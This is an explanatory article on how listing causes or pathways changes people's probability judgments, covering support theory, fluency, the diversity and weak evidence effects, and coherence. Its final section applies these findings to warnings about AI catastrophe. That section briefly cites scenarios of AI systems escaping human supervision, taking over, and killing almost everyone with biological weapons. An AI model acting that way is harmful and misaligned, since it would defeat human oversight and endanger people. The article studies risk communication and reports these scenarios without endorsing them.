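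The researchers conclude that officials who want to convey that a risk is high may do better to emphasize the total probability than to list the probability of each cause. They recognize that this conflicts with giving people all the available information. In Rady News' *The More Specifics People Have on Potential Dangers* (2022), Karmarkar advises communicators to consider what behavior they want the information to encourage. This advice is about persuasion and is less helpful to someone who only wants readers to understand the risk correctly.

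Leaving out the numbers is not a good solution for that purpose, because lists of causes without probabilities raised the ratings in both experiments that included them. The University of Oregon's *When doctors skip the numbers, patients may misjudge health risks* reports that Ellen Peters and colleagues encourage doctors to give numbers and warn that patients often overestimate risks described only in words.

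Ingendahl and colleagues recommend that communicators either make the separate probabilities easy to understand or omit them. For a drug that causes headaches in 20% of patients, a message could state the total first and then explain that it is the sum of 12%, 5% and 3%. This explanation may not be enough, because in two of the original supplementary experiments some people still gave very low ratings even though the text mentioned adding up the probabilities. Having people solve an addition problem worked better, but few readers of a health leaflet will do that.

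A chart requires less effort from readers. Mourali and Yang report that stacked bars, which place one risk on top of another, help correct the misperception about side effects. *Using Separate Single-Outcome Risk Presentations Instead of Integrated Multioutcome Formats Improves Comprehension* (Wallace, Weissler and colleagues, 2024) found that people understood the risks of different outcomes better when each had its own display. The best display probably depends on whether the reader needs a total, since judging the overall chance of a headache means combining the risks from the three proteins, while comparing two different harms means keeping their risks separate.

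## Can detail lower the judgment even when the listed items are typical?

A list may also lower the judgment because extra detail makes an event seem less simple, and people take the difficulty of thinking about it as a sign that it is unlikely. Redden and Frederick proposed this explanation for their six studies, in which unpacking often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already bring the listed details to mind easily. On their account, a list can have this effect without naming an odd component such as cirrhosis or putting a small percentage beside each pathway.

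Suppose one person judges how likely a colleague is to change jobs "in the first half of next year", and another judges how likely she is to do so "in January, February, March, April, May or June of next year". The list is complete, everyone knows which months belong on it, and none of them is an odd example. The narrow interpretation therefore does not predict a lower answer from the second person. Redden and Frederick's account does, because the six names take more effort to read than the short phrase and add no information.

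### Difficulty as a sign of low probability

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy it feels to take something in or think about it. Schwarz and colleagues (2021) review how fluency influences consumer behavior and judgments of truth and beauty. They explain this influence with feelings-as-information theory, which holds that people use their feelings while thinking about something as information about it. Someone who finds a sentence easy to read may therefore be more inclined to believe it, even if the ease comes only from the wording.

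Redden and Frederick describe difficulty as one effect of a list, which works against the others, including the reminders that support theory relies on. The drop in judged probability should therefore be greatest when people already have the listed details in mind, because reminders then add little and the difficulty remains.

As an invented example, suppose a packed description has a support of 30 and its alternative has 20, which gives a judged probability of 0.60. Suppose also that the difficulty of reading a list reduces support by 4.

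| What the list names | Support added by reminders | Support lost to difficulty | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components that people already had in mind | 0 | 4 | 26 / 46 = 0.57 |
| Components that people had overlooked | 6 | 4 | 32 / 52 = 0.62 |

Judgments drop in the first case and rise in the second, although the difficulty is the same in both. The idea that lists are harder to process is therefore compatible with the higher judgments in the trial problem, where the list named a hung jury. But unless researchers measure the difficulty and the strength of the reminders separately, they can explain a rise by saying that the reminders were stronger and a drop by saying that the difficulty was greater.

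### What the evidence for this process leaves open

Redden and Frederick also collected evidence about how people reached their judgments. They report that the added detail made events seem less simple, and that people took the resulting difficulty as a sign that the event was less likely. In most of the typicality experiments, researchers inferred what people were thinking from their probability judgments alone. Still, at least two other explanations also connect detail with a lower judgment.

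One possible explanation is that people confuse alternatives with requirements. An event that seems complicated may appear to need many things to go right, as a plan with six steps does. A reader who thinks of a list of six possible months this way would judge the job change less likely, even if she found the list easy to read, because she would misunderstand how the event can happen.

Averaging could also lower the judgment. If people judge a packed description from a single overall impression, as Koehler and colleagues concluded, then "the first half of next year" may feel like one long period with plenty of time for a job change. Listing the months divides it into six short periods, and a job change in any one of them seems unlikely. Someone who averages those six impressions will give a lower answer, even though each month is familiar and typical.

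An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the words the same and changing only how easy they are to read, for instance by using a clear or a faint typeface. Both versions describe the same months and seem to require the same things, so neither averaging nor the confusion with requirements predicts a lower judgment for the faint version. The fluency account predicts one, provided readers don't realize that the typeface is making the text harder to read.

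### Imagining reasons for a product to fail

Difficulty can also come from having to think of the components oneself. Biswas, Keller and Burman (2012), in *Making probability judgments of future product failures*, studied mental unpacking, in which consumers imagine reasons why a product might fail. Consumers who did this judged a failure more probable than those who did not. But as they unpacked more, the judged probability followed an inverted U, rising at first and then falling.

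Biswas and colleagues propose two opposing processes. Imagining a cause makes the failure seem more probable, while struggling to think of more causes makes it seem less probable. The next table uses invented numbers to show how the two can combine into an inverted U. A consumer who imagines no reasons puts the chance of failure at 20%. Each additional pair of reasons raises that estimate by less than the pair before, while the growing difficulty of finding reasons lowers it by more each time.

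| Reasons imagined | Percentage points added by the reasons | Percentage points lost to difficulty | Judged probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Two | 10 | 1 | 29% |
| Four | 15 | 4 | 31% |
| Six | 18 | 9 | 29% |
| Eight | 19 | 16 | 23% |

If people add up their reasons, weaker and weaker ones alone would only make the judgment level off. A second process is needed to lower it. In this example, the judgment falls from 31% to 23%, but even with eight reasons it stays above the 20% of someone who imagined none. This inverted U shows that extensive unpacking can raise the judgment less than moderate unpacking does. A reversed unpacking effect would require a judgment below the one for the packed description.

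A similar pattern appears when people judge themselves. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe an earlier experiment in which some participants recalled 6 examples of their own assertive behavior and others recalled 12. Those who recalled 12 rated themselves as less assertive, although they had produced twice as much evidence of being assertive. Winkielman and colleagues expected a similar effect when people judge their own memory, because someone who struggles to recall many events may blame a poor memory rather than the number of events requested.

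People probably name their best examples first, so in such a task the eleventh and twelfth may be weak, and the sixth reason for a product to fail may be far-fetched. If people average the strength of their examples, the weak ones will lower the judgment whether or not they were hard to find. Researchers could test this by telling some participants beforehand that everyone finds it hard to think of so many reasons. If difficulty causes the lower judgment, the warning should shrink the effect, because participants would have less reason to take their own difficulty as a sign that the product is reliable. If averaging causes it, the warning should make little difference, because the reasons would be just as weak.

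The product study also differs from Redden and Frederick's account. A consumer who runs out of reasons has learned something about the product, because one with few faults offers fewer reasons to imagine. The effort of reading the names of six months, by contrast, is not evidence about a colleague's plans.

### How the predictions differ

The table compares the fluency account with the narrow interpretation.

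| Type of list | Narrow interpretation | Fluency account |
|---|---|---|
| Long list of typical components | No change, because people would have thought of these anyway | Lower, because the list adds effort and few reminders |
| Short list of atypical components with little support | Lower, because they replace stronger components | Little change, or higher if the list reminds people of something they had overlooked |
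| The same components in a form that is easier to read | The same judgment as for the harder version | Higher than for the harder version |

Results for typical components don't decide between the two accounts. Listing typical components left the judgment about the same in the 2001 experiment, but its lists were very short. "Tarantulas or some other types of pets" is barely harder to read than "some types of pets". In their study of task duration, Hadjichristidis and colleagues likewise named only one typical part of getting ready for a date.

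Short atypical lists are a bigger problem for the fluency account. The single word "horses" lowered the judgment by more than 11 points, which is a large drop to attribute to difficulty processing one familiar word. The word could still be hard to process because it is unexpected in a question about pets that a child hates. Scissors and a stapler should then also cause some difficulty as examples of tools, but the 2004 experiments found that atypical components with strong support raise the judgment. The fluency account would have to assume that the reminders outweigh the surprise in that case but not in the case of the horses.

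In three of the four scene experiments, lists of likely objects and lists of unlikely objects moved the judgment in opposite directions. Length cannot explain that contrast, because the two kinds of list were about the same length. The lottery experiment casts doubt on another explanation, that a list lowers the judgment when it is hard to take in. Tickets 70, 72 and 74 form a neat sequence that is presumably at least as easy to take in as 57, 74 and 89, but people who read the neat list gave lower judgments.

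Fluency is also a poor general explanation of the ratings for pathways with stated probabilities. Karmarkar and Kupor found that a list of seven flea names without numbers raised the rating, even though names such as "siphonaptera" and "culex" are hard to read. The rating dropped when the list included numbers. They attribute this drop to extra thinking and contrast it with biases that involve little thought. Using a feeling of difficulty as a cue would be closer to those biases.

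Fluency may still have had an effect in Redden and Frederick's own studies. But it seems to add to the explanations based on typicality and support rather than replace them, and its effect is easiest to see when a list tells people nothing they didn't already know.

### How secure the fluency effect is

The evidence for this finding still comes mainly from those six studies. No direct replication seems to have been published, and Redden's list of publications, which runs to 2024, includes no later paper on unpacking. This isn't evidence against the result, but it leaves one pair of researchers as the main source for both the drop and its explanation.

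Researchers have tested a related claim about truth more thoroughly. People tend to agree more with statements like "trains are more reliable than buses" than with statements like "buses are less reliable than trains", although both describe the same comparison. An earlier study attributed this to fluency, on the grounds that "more" is easier to process than "less". *More is easier* (Skylark, 2021) found this difference in seven studies, so the pattern itself looks reliable.

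The fluency explanation had less support. In two of the studies, Skylark warned people not to base their answers on how fluent the sentences were, and the warning had no meaningful effect. But where people found the "more" statements more credible, they also read them faster, and reading time accounted for part of the difference in agreement. In another set of comparisons, the wording did not affect credibility and reading times hardly differed. Skylark concludes that the fluency explanation has some limited support. FORRT's *Less is more*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Skylark's work as the only recorded replication of the earlier study and classes the outcome as mixed.

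Neither the failed warning nor the reading times are decisive. The warning may have failed because people can't correct for a feeling whose influence they can't detect. People may also read a statement faster because they already find it believable, so the speed could result from the judgment rather than cause it. The same doubt applies to any study of unpacking that measures how difficult a description seems without also changing the difficulty directly.

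Research on lists of causes gives a rough idea of how often difficulty lowers the judgment overall. Karmarkar and Kupor cite studies in which listing causes or pathways raised the judged probability of a patient's survival, a financial audit's outcome and a trial's verdict. They cite the product study for the same effect, but don't mention the fall at higher levels of unpacking. All of these lists presumably took more effort to read or produce than the packed description, so any decrease caused by difficulty was usually smaller than the increase caused by the reminders.

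The spending studies in *Bigger Not Better* suggest the same thing. Unpacking raised people's predictions even where those predictions had been accurate on average, which means people had not been overlooking much overall. But they were predicting amounts, and difficulty in thinking through a week may make it seem more expensive, whereas the same difficulty may make an event seem less likely.

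## Is the lower judgment an error or a reasonable inference?

Judging an unpacked description less probable than the packed one breaks the rules of probability only if people take both to mean the same event and have the same information about it. Someone who reads about a businessman's trip to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city" might think the question is about Eastern Europe. She might also understand the question but infer something about the trip from the choice to name those three cities. If she does neither, her lower judgment is incoherent because it conflicts with the one she would have given for the packed description.

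### Reading the question too narrowly

Suppose the businessman has a 20% chance of traveling to a European city next month and a 5% chance of traveling to an Eastern European one. A person who thinks the question is about Eastern Europe should answer 5%. She has misread the question, but 5% is the correct probability for the event she has in mind.

To prevent such misreadings, researchers state the alternative, in this case "as opposed to not travelling to any European city". If the question is read narrowly, a trip to Paris fits neither side, which gives the reader a reason to reconsider. The phrase "as opposed to loving all pets" served the same purpose in the 2001 experiment. Hadjichristidis and colleagues accept that students might treat "horses" as a cue to what the experimenter means by "pets", but argue that the clause rules out students simply judging a different category. That claim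 is a little too strong, since a reader can skip the clause or fail to see what it implies.

However, not every change of meaning would explain the drop. A student who doesn't normally count horses as pets may start to do so when the question mentions them. This makes the event "Sarah hates some types of pets" broader, so it cannot become less probable. A change of meaning could lower the student's answer only if it narrowed the category, for instance to large animals that live outdoors.

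#### The diversity effect

The best evidence on misreading comes from the experiments on similar and diverse lists, with about 1,100 participants. People gave higher probability judgments for diverse lists, which Hadjichristidis and colleagues call the diversity effect. One of their diverse lists was "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city", and the similar version named Warsaw, Budapest and Prague.

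The researchers predicted the effect from earlier work by Daniel Osherson and others on how people generalize. People more readily believe that all animals have a feature when told that tigers, chimps and mice have it than when told that tigers, lions and jaguars do. Osherson argues that this is because the first three animals cover the category better. Coverage is the average similarity between each category member that comes to mind and the listed example closest to it. The table calculates coverage for three cities, using invented similarities from 0 to 1.

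| City that comes to mind | Similarity to the closest of Warsaw, Budapest and Prague | Similarity to the closest of Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Lyon | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Stockholm | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Average (coverage) | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Misreading the descriptions would also explain the effect, since listing three Eastern European cities suggests a narrower category than listing three cities from different parts of the continent. The second experiment therefore tested what people thought the descriptions included. The 102 participants read predictions that a man called Paolo had made about a woman called Maria, such as that she went on vacation to "Austria, Germany, Switzerland or some other European country". They judged whether various facts, such as Maria having gone to Spain, supported the prediction. Participants who just hadn't thought of Spain should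 still say yes, because it is a European country, while those who took the prediction to be about German-speaking countries should say no.

On average, participants classified all five facts correctly for 10.57 of the 12 predictions with diverse lists and 9.62 with similar ones. Three categories accounted for the significant differences. The table shows how many people misclassified at least one fact.

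| Category | After a diverse list | After a similar list |
|---|---|---|
| Presents for Mother's Day | 1 of 47 | 12 of 55 |
| Scientific fields | 9 of 47 | 21 of 55 |
| Family activities | 3 of 47 | 21 of 55 |

(The article gives the group sizes the other way round, with 55 people in the diverse group. But 55 whole-number scores cannot average 10.57, while 47 can, and the article's other statistics also fit the sizes in the table.)

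All three categories have vague boundaries. People can reasonably disagree about whether cognitive science is a scientific field, so a list of biology, pharmacology and medicine may have settled that question for them without causing a mistake. The test also made errors more likely after lists of similar examples, because the researchers had chosen facts that resembled the examples in the diverse lists. Even so, the researchers found no significant misreading in nine of the 12 categories.

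Misreading also did not account for the diversity effect in the earlier experiments. In the two studies that measured probabilities for all 12 items, diverse lists raised the average judgment for the three vague categories by about 8 and 7 percentage points, compared with lists of similar components. For the other nine categories, the increases were 5 and 4 points. The difference between the vague categories and the others was not significant (p = .15). Misreading may have added to the effect, but most of it remains when the vague categories are excluded.

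#### What people recalled

In the third experiment, the researchers used only questions that people had not significantly misread. One was how likely a randomly chosen 40-year-old Italian man is to own a car, and the other was how likely a person is to have had an illness in the last six months. On the 11-point scale, the mean judgment was 7.59 (about 66%) for diverse lists and 7.05 (about 61%) for similar lists.

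Hadjichristidis and colleagues expected diverse lists to bring more of the category to mind. They asked people to name examples and to rate how easy it was to think of more. The ease ratings hardly differed, at 4.09 for diverse lists and 3.94 for similar ones on a 7-point scale. Across all participants, those whose examples came from more categories actually gave lower probabilities. This was because people named examples from more categories for the illness question and gave higher probabilities for the car question. Within each question, the relationship disappeared.

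People may instead judge the event by how well the listed examples represent the category, which would be a mistake. Marseilles and Helsinki may represent Europe better than Budapest and Prague do, but that does not affect whether a businessman will travel.

The difference is hardest to defend as reasonable in the lottery experiment. The 297 participants knew exactly which tickets counted. They also knew the rules of the draw, so they could learn nothing about the chance of winning from the choice of tickets 70, 72 and 74 as examples. The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but neither misreading nor a sensible inference explains it well.

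All this evidence comes from comparing one list with another. Hadjichristidis and colleagues say theirs was the first direct test of misreading in unpacking research, but it did not include atypical lists, so misreading remains possible for Sarah and the horses. It seems less likely for "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease", because it is hard to see what narrower category those three would suggest.

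### Learning from the choice of examples

A listener can understand a question perfectly and still have a good reason to lower her estimate. If someone trying to convince her that an event will happen can name only unlikely ways it could happen, there may be no likelier ones.

#### The weak evidence effect

In 2011, Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported what they called the weak evidence effect. People can consider an outcome less likely after receiving weak evidence for it than after receiving none, according to a summary from Brown University (2011), where the three worked. In one question, people read that widespread use of hybrid and electric cars could reduce carbon emissions, and judged how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric in 2025. Some also read that a bill passed by the Senate offered buyers a $250 tax credit. This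 group gave lower answers, according to *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a forum post about the study. Yet other people who saw only the sentence about the tax credit rated it as evidence that more people would buy such cars.

Fernbach told ABC News (2011) that people focus too much on the weak evidence and are less likely to consider other facts. This resembles atypical components replacing typical ones, as when people think about the tax credit instead of fuel prices or better batteries. He also said that participants in all five experiments had to decide quickly.

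Unlike a listed disease, the tax credit is a new fact. People who read about it had more information than those who did not, so description invariance does not require the two groups to agree. If the first group's answers were wrong, it was because they treated evidence for the outcome as evidence against it.

The lower judgment may not be an error. A commenter on *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* objects that a careful reasoner should consider both the evidence and why someone reported it. If a $250 credit is the most encouraging policy a supporter of electric cars can mention, the outlook for electric cars is probably poor.

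#### When the inference is justified

Suppose Ana wants to know whether a bakery will close within a year. She thinks it is equally likely to be deep in debt or financially sound. An indebted bakery has a 40% chance of closing and a sound one 10%, so her estimate is 25%. A critic then tells her that the bakery could close because of "a burst pipe, a feud between the owners or some other problem". Ana already knew how often pipes burst and owners quarrel, so she can learn only that the critic mentioned these problems and not debt.

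If the critic knows the accounts and always gives the strongest reasons she has, she would almost certainly mention a large debt. Say there is a 10% chance that she would leave it out. If there is no debt, she has only the weak reasons to offer. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of debt after Ana hears the list, then yields

P(debt | list) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.09

Ana now estimates the chance that the bakery will close at 0.09 × 40% + 0.91 × 10%, or about 13%. Her estimate has fallen by half because she now thinks "some other problem" probably does not include debt. The next table shows how this depends on the way the critic chooses her examples.

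| How the critic chooses | Chance of this list if the bakery is in debt | Chance of this list if it is sound | Ana's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest reasons, and she knows the accounts | 10% | 100% | 13% |
| Strongest reasons, but she rarely hears about debts | 80% | 100% | 23% |
| Most vivid problems | 70% | 70% | 25% |
| Two drawn at random from the same ten problems for every bakery | 2.2% | 2.2% | 25% |

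The list should change Ana's estimate only if the critic's chance of giving it depends on whether the bakery has debts. A critic who wants a good story will pick the burst pipe and the feud whether or not there are debts, so Ana should keep her estimate at 25%. The same is true if the critic draws from a fixed set of ten problems. If the critic drew at random from this bakery's own problems, a list without debt would be slight evidence that there was none.

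#### Whether people reason this way

In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) tested this with a game. Two contestants see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, that are hidden from a judge. Each contestant shows the judge one stick. One contestant wins if the judge decides the five sticks average more than 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides they average less.

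Suppose the contestant who argues for "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. Taken at face value, the stick is weak evidence for her side. But if she always shows her longest stick, the other four are at most 6 inches long, and an average above 5 inches becomes unlikely.

The 723 participants first said which stick each contestant would choose from an example set. They then played the judge and gave their verdict on a slider, where 50 was neutral. Two-thirds of them had expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When this group saw a weak stick, their average verdict was 34.7, against the contestant who had shown it. The others, who had not expected this, averaged 50.1.

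The researchers measured these expectations rather than assigning them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought about the game. A rival model, in which any evidence below a minimum strength counts against the claim, fitted the verdicts almost as well. But that model does not predict the link between people's expectations and their verdicts, which is the best evidence that many of them were reasoning about the contestant's choice.

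Barnett and colleagues identify two other limits on when the inference makes sense. They cite work on faint praise suggesting that "James has very good handwriting" implies he has no greater virtues only if the speaker knows him well. A speaker may also hold back her strongest evidence to seem neutral, in which case the listener should not conclude that it doesn't exist.

#### How far this excuses the reversed unpacking effect

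An experimenter who asks about the causes of death is not trying to persuade anyone that diseases are deadly. Participants also know that people die of heart disease and cancer, and the choice of cirrhosis as an example gives them no reason to think these deaths are rarer than they thought. The inference is just as weak for the infection from flea bites, because participants had already read that the total probability was 58%.

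The lower judgment is easier to defend as a reasonable inference in Sarah's case. The researchers invented her, so a student might assume that they know which pets she hates and that "horses" is the best example they could offer, which would lower the answer. The priming result fits this explanation, because a word on a memory list is not a claim about Sarah. But a student could just as reasonably take the question as a hint that Sarah hates horses, which should raise the answer. The 2001 experiment did not vary what students believed about how the researchers had chosen the examples, so it cannot show whether they made either inference.

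A person who has learned something from a list should apply it to the packed description too. After hearing the critic, Ana should put the chance that "the bakery will close" at 13%, the same as for the longer description. In the scene experiments, the effect of an unlikely list carried over to a later question that listed nothing. People may have learned from the list, or they may have reused a first answer that was too low.

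### What coherence requires

If a person takes both descriptions to mean the same event and has the same information in each case, coherence requires her to give them the same probability. Suppose she would give "a disease" 60% as the cause of a death and "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" 50%. For a ticket that pays $100 if the description is true, she should then regard $60 as a fair price with the first description and $50 with the second. Someone could sell her the first ticket for $60 and buy the second from her for $50. The descriptions are true in exactly the same cases, so the payouts cancel and she loses $10 whatever the cause of death.

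The certain loss proves that her two prices cannot both be right, but not which one she should change. The unpacked answer is exactly right if diseases cause 50% of the deaths in question, but the packed answer is closer if they cause 70%. She could also make her answers coherent by saying 5% both times, which would be further from the truth in either case. Coherence is more informative about the four college majors in the Stanford study, because when a person's answers total more than 100%, at least one must be too high.

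Researchers could check the accuracy of predictions in the spending studies because participants later reported what they had spent. Unpacking made some predictions more accurate and others less accurate. The lottery had a correct answer of 50%, but participants answered on a six-point scale from "not at all probable" to "very probable". No point on that scale clearly corresponds to 50%, so the averages do not show which list led to the better judgment.

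A reasonable inference can also make a judgment less accurate. Suppose the bakery is in debt, so its chance of closing is 40%, and the critic happened to leave that out. Ana was right to lower her estimate from 25% to 13%, given what she knew, but the change moved her further from the correct figure. Conversely, a person who neglects cancer because a question mentions cirrhosis is making a mistake, but it may bring her closer to the correct figure if her answer to the packed question would have been too high.

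## When could spelling out AI catastrophe pathways make the risk seem smaller?

Public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) come in both packed and unpacked forms. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* calls for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, without mentioning how extinction could happen. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped create modern AI, unpacked the same risk in a 2026 BBC interview. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that AI could cause chaos by talking to people, design biological and computer viruses, or carry out cyberattacks, and that there were "countless other ways".

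Hinton's last phrase is a catch-all. The summary above the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has a similar list (hacking, bioweapons and the seizure of critical infrastructure) without one. A reader who takes that list as complete can reasonably judge a catastrophe through one of those pathways less likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind, and that lower estimate wouldn't be a reversed unpacking effect.

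None of the unpacking experiments described so far involved AI, so any prediction extends results about diseases, pets, photos and fleas to an event that has never happened. The lack of past cases may make a drop in judged probability more likely. People can't base their estimates on how often AI catastrophes have occurred, so they may judge by resemblance instead, which Hadjichristidis and colleagues link to averaging.

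### Which lists should lower the judgment

The table applies the earlier results to invented messages about an AI catastrophe. Each message ends with "or in any other way".

| Pathways in the message | Example | Predicted judgment, compared with the packed message |
|---|---|---|
| Far-fetched to this audience, and not already in mind | "through insect-sized drones, hypnotic videos …" | Lower |
| Similar to one another | "through attacks on power grids, water systems, phone networks …" | Lower than with a varied list, and perhaps lower than the packed message |
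| Each with a small stated probability | "4% through a virus, 3% through cyberattacks …" | Lower |
| Narrower than the audience's main worry | "through a virus, a cyberattack …", for people who mainly fear losing control of AI | Lower |
| Plausible but overlooked | "through armies handing decisions to systems they cannot check …" | Higher |
| Typical and already in mind | Whatever this audience thinks of first | About the same |

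The predictions depend on the audience. A virologist and an accountant may disagree about whether an engineered virus is far-fetched, so the same list could make the risk seem larger to one and smaller to the other.

A pathway can also be unlikely but still typical, like a shark attack among deaths caused by wild animals. Many people who hear "AI catastrophe" probably think of robots turning on their makers, as in films, even if they consider this very unlikely. Adding "a robot uprising" to the message could therefore help decide between the narrow interpretation, which predicts little change in perceived risk, and the sampling model, which predicts a drop.

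The prediction that listing small probabilities can make a risk seem smaller comes from Karmarkar and Kupor's experiments. A message about AI catastrophe might split a 10% risk into pathways with probabilities of 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%.

For AI, the most important case may be when specific examples displace a broader worry. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The worry is that people could no longer stop a system more capable than they are, whichever route it took. If a message lists a virus and a cyberattack instead, readers may think about vaccines and backup generators. They may have good answers to both threats and never consider whether anyone could defend against all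 the others.

### One list and two readers

Suppose Leo and Maya each put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%. In support theory, this means each gives the catastrophe a support of 10 and its alternative a support of 90. Leo is thinking of rebellious robots, and Maya of people losing control of very capable systems. Both then read that a catastrophe could happen "through an engineered virus, a cyberattack on power grids or in any other way".

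Leo had never connected AI with viruses or power grids, and he finds both more plausible routes to catastrophe than robots. Maya, who works in public health, thinks existing defenses would probably contain either threat.

| | Leo | Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the pathway already in mind | 10 (robots) | 10 (loss of control) |
| Support for the virus | 12 | 3 |
| Support for the cyberattack | 6 | 1 |
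| Judgment of the packed description | 10% | 10% |
| Judgment if the listed pathways replace the earlier one | 18 / 108 = 17% | 4 / 94 = 4% |
| Judgment if they add to the earlier one | 28 / 118 = 24% | 14 / 104 = 13% |

If the listed pathways replace what each reader had in mind, Leo's answer rises to 17% and Maya's falls to 4%, but their average only moves from 10% to 10.5%. A poll that reported only the average would seem to show that the message had no effect.

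Maya's answer falls only because she stops thinking about loss of control. If she added two weak pathways to her original worry, her answer would rise to 13%. A communicator who wanted to prevent the drop could keep the broad worry in the list, for example by writing "because people lose control of AI systems, through an engineered virus, or in any other way". (These pathways overlap, since a system outside human control might release the virus, but the catch-all still makes the whole sentence cover every AI catastrophe.)

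Leo may have good reason to raise his answer, because he has learned of routes he had overlooked. Maya has learned nothing that makes a loss of control less likely, so her lower answer is harder to defend.

### The dispute over concrete scenarios

Some writers on AI risk tell a complete story rather than just listing pathways. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI companies automate their own research. In one of its two endings, AI systems kill almost everyone with biological weapons. The authors offered the scenario as a best guess and argued that working through it in full made them notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed.

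A story can also show how AI could kill people, which a packed warning does not. Someone who cannot imagine how software could do this may treat that as a reason to think it won't. Describing one plausible route should raise this reader's estimate of the risk, much as naming a hung jury raised estimates in the trial problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares include a takeover story about an AI system called Sable in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they do not present it as a forecast. They claim to know who would win the contest but not how, just as a person can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. According to International Business Times, the book argues more generally that AI capabilities have no ceiling at the human level, that the goals engineers specify in training will not remain the ones that matter, and that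 engineers cannot inspect what a system they have "grown" is planning. Readers can reject every event in the Sable story without answering any of those claims.

In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that *AI 2027* strings together many uncertain steps, whose joint probability is very low. This is a sound reason not to treat the story as a forecast. By itself, it doesn't undermine the general claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, since that could happen in some other way.

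A critic can still treat a weak story as evidence against the general claim. If people who have studied the danger for years can offer only a far-fetched route, perhaps no better one exists. The strength of this inference depends on how the writers chose their example, as it did for the critic of the bakery. *AI 2027* was a best guess, so a serious flaw in it is some evidence against its authors' wider view. Yudkowsky and Soares chose their story to illustrate a claim about all routes, and perhaps to hold the reader's attention, so its flaws are weaker evidence.

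It also matters whether the flaw affects only that story. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 1%. If a critic shows that the particular virus in one route could not work, the total falls from 10% to 9%. But if every route requires AI systems to escape human supervision, and a critic shows that this is only half as likely as people thought, the total falls to 5%. Defenders of the general claim cannot dismiss this second objection by pointing to the other routes, because it makes those less likely too.

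Other critics object that AI catastrophe gets too much attention, which is not a claim about its probability. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the view that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts from present harms such as discrimination. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 26% of people disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, and 36% of those mentioned that other priorities were more important. Agreement with a warning is therefore a poor measure of how probable people think the danger is.

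### Why a detailed story is improbable

Yudkowsky himself warned against detailed predictions in an earlier essay, *Burdensome Details*. He describes a 1982 experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though an invasion of Poland was only one of the ways a suspension could come about.

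He advises adding up the improbability of every detail in bits, where each bit halves the probability. A claim with a probability of one in two has 1 bit of improbability, and one with a probability of one in 16 has 4 bits. If the claims are independent, together they have 5 bits, or a probability of one in 32. People who average the two claims instead of adding their bits will let a plausible detail make up for an implausible one.

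In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone describes a slide into nanotechnological war that begins when China refuses to obey an arms control agreement. Yudkowsky asks how the speaker knows it will be China. The same question applies to the countries, companies and dates in any AI scenario.

The forecasters' mistake was to rate the detailed story as more probable than the event it leads to. Lowering the probability of the event because the story is improbable is a different mistake. If France wins the World Cup, it will have beaten particular teams by particular scores. That exact sequence would have had a tiny probability before the tournament, but this doesn't mean France had almost no chance of winning. Yudkowsky's essay suggests comparing the detailed story with the same outcome "for any reason", which guards against both mistakes.

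The experiment also makes it harder to predict how scenarios will affect judgments of AI risk. A detailed pathway can make an event seem more likely by supplying a believable cause, even though the pathway is less probable than the event itself. Whether a scenario raises or lowers the judged risk should depend on whether readers find that cause believable.

### Question wording in surveys of AI researchers

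AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, regularly surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues. The survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) included three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent received one version at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The table shows the mean answers.

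| Stated cause | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 15.7% (149 people) | 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 20.5% (162 people) | 19.4% (661 people) |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | Not asked | 14.4% (655 people) |

Human extinction caused by losing control of an advanced AI system is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more probable than AI-caused extinction overall. Yet in 2023, researchers asked about a loss of control gave a mean estimate 3.2 percentage points higher than those asked about AI advances in general, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors. The median was 10% for the loss-of-control version of the question and 5% for the other two versions.

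This suggests that naming a plausible pathway in a question raises the judged probability, as in the forecasters' case of Poland. It doesn't test unpacking, because the question about control describes a narrower event and has no catch-all. An unpacked version would ask about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems, or any other result of future AI advances".

Some respondents may also have read "human inability to control" AI as something that will happen, and so judged how likely extinction would be if control had already failed. That conditional probability could easily be higher than the probability of extinction from AI in general.

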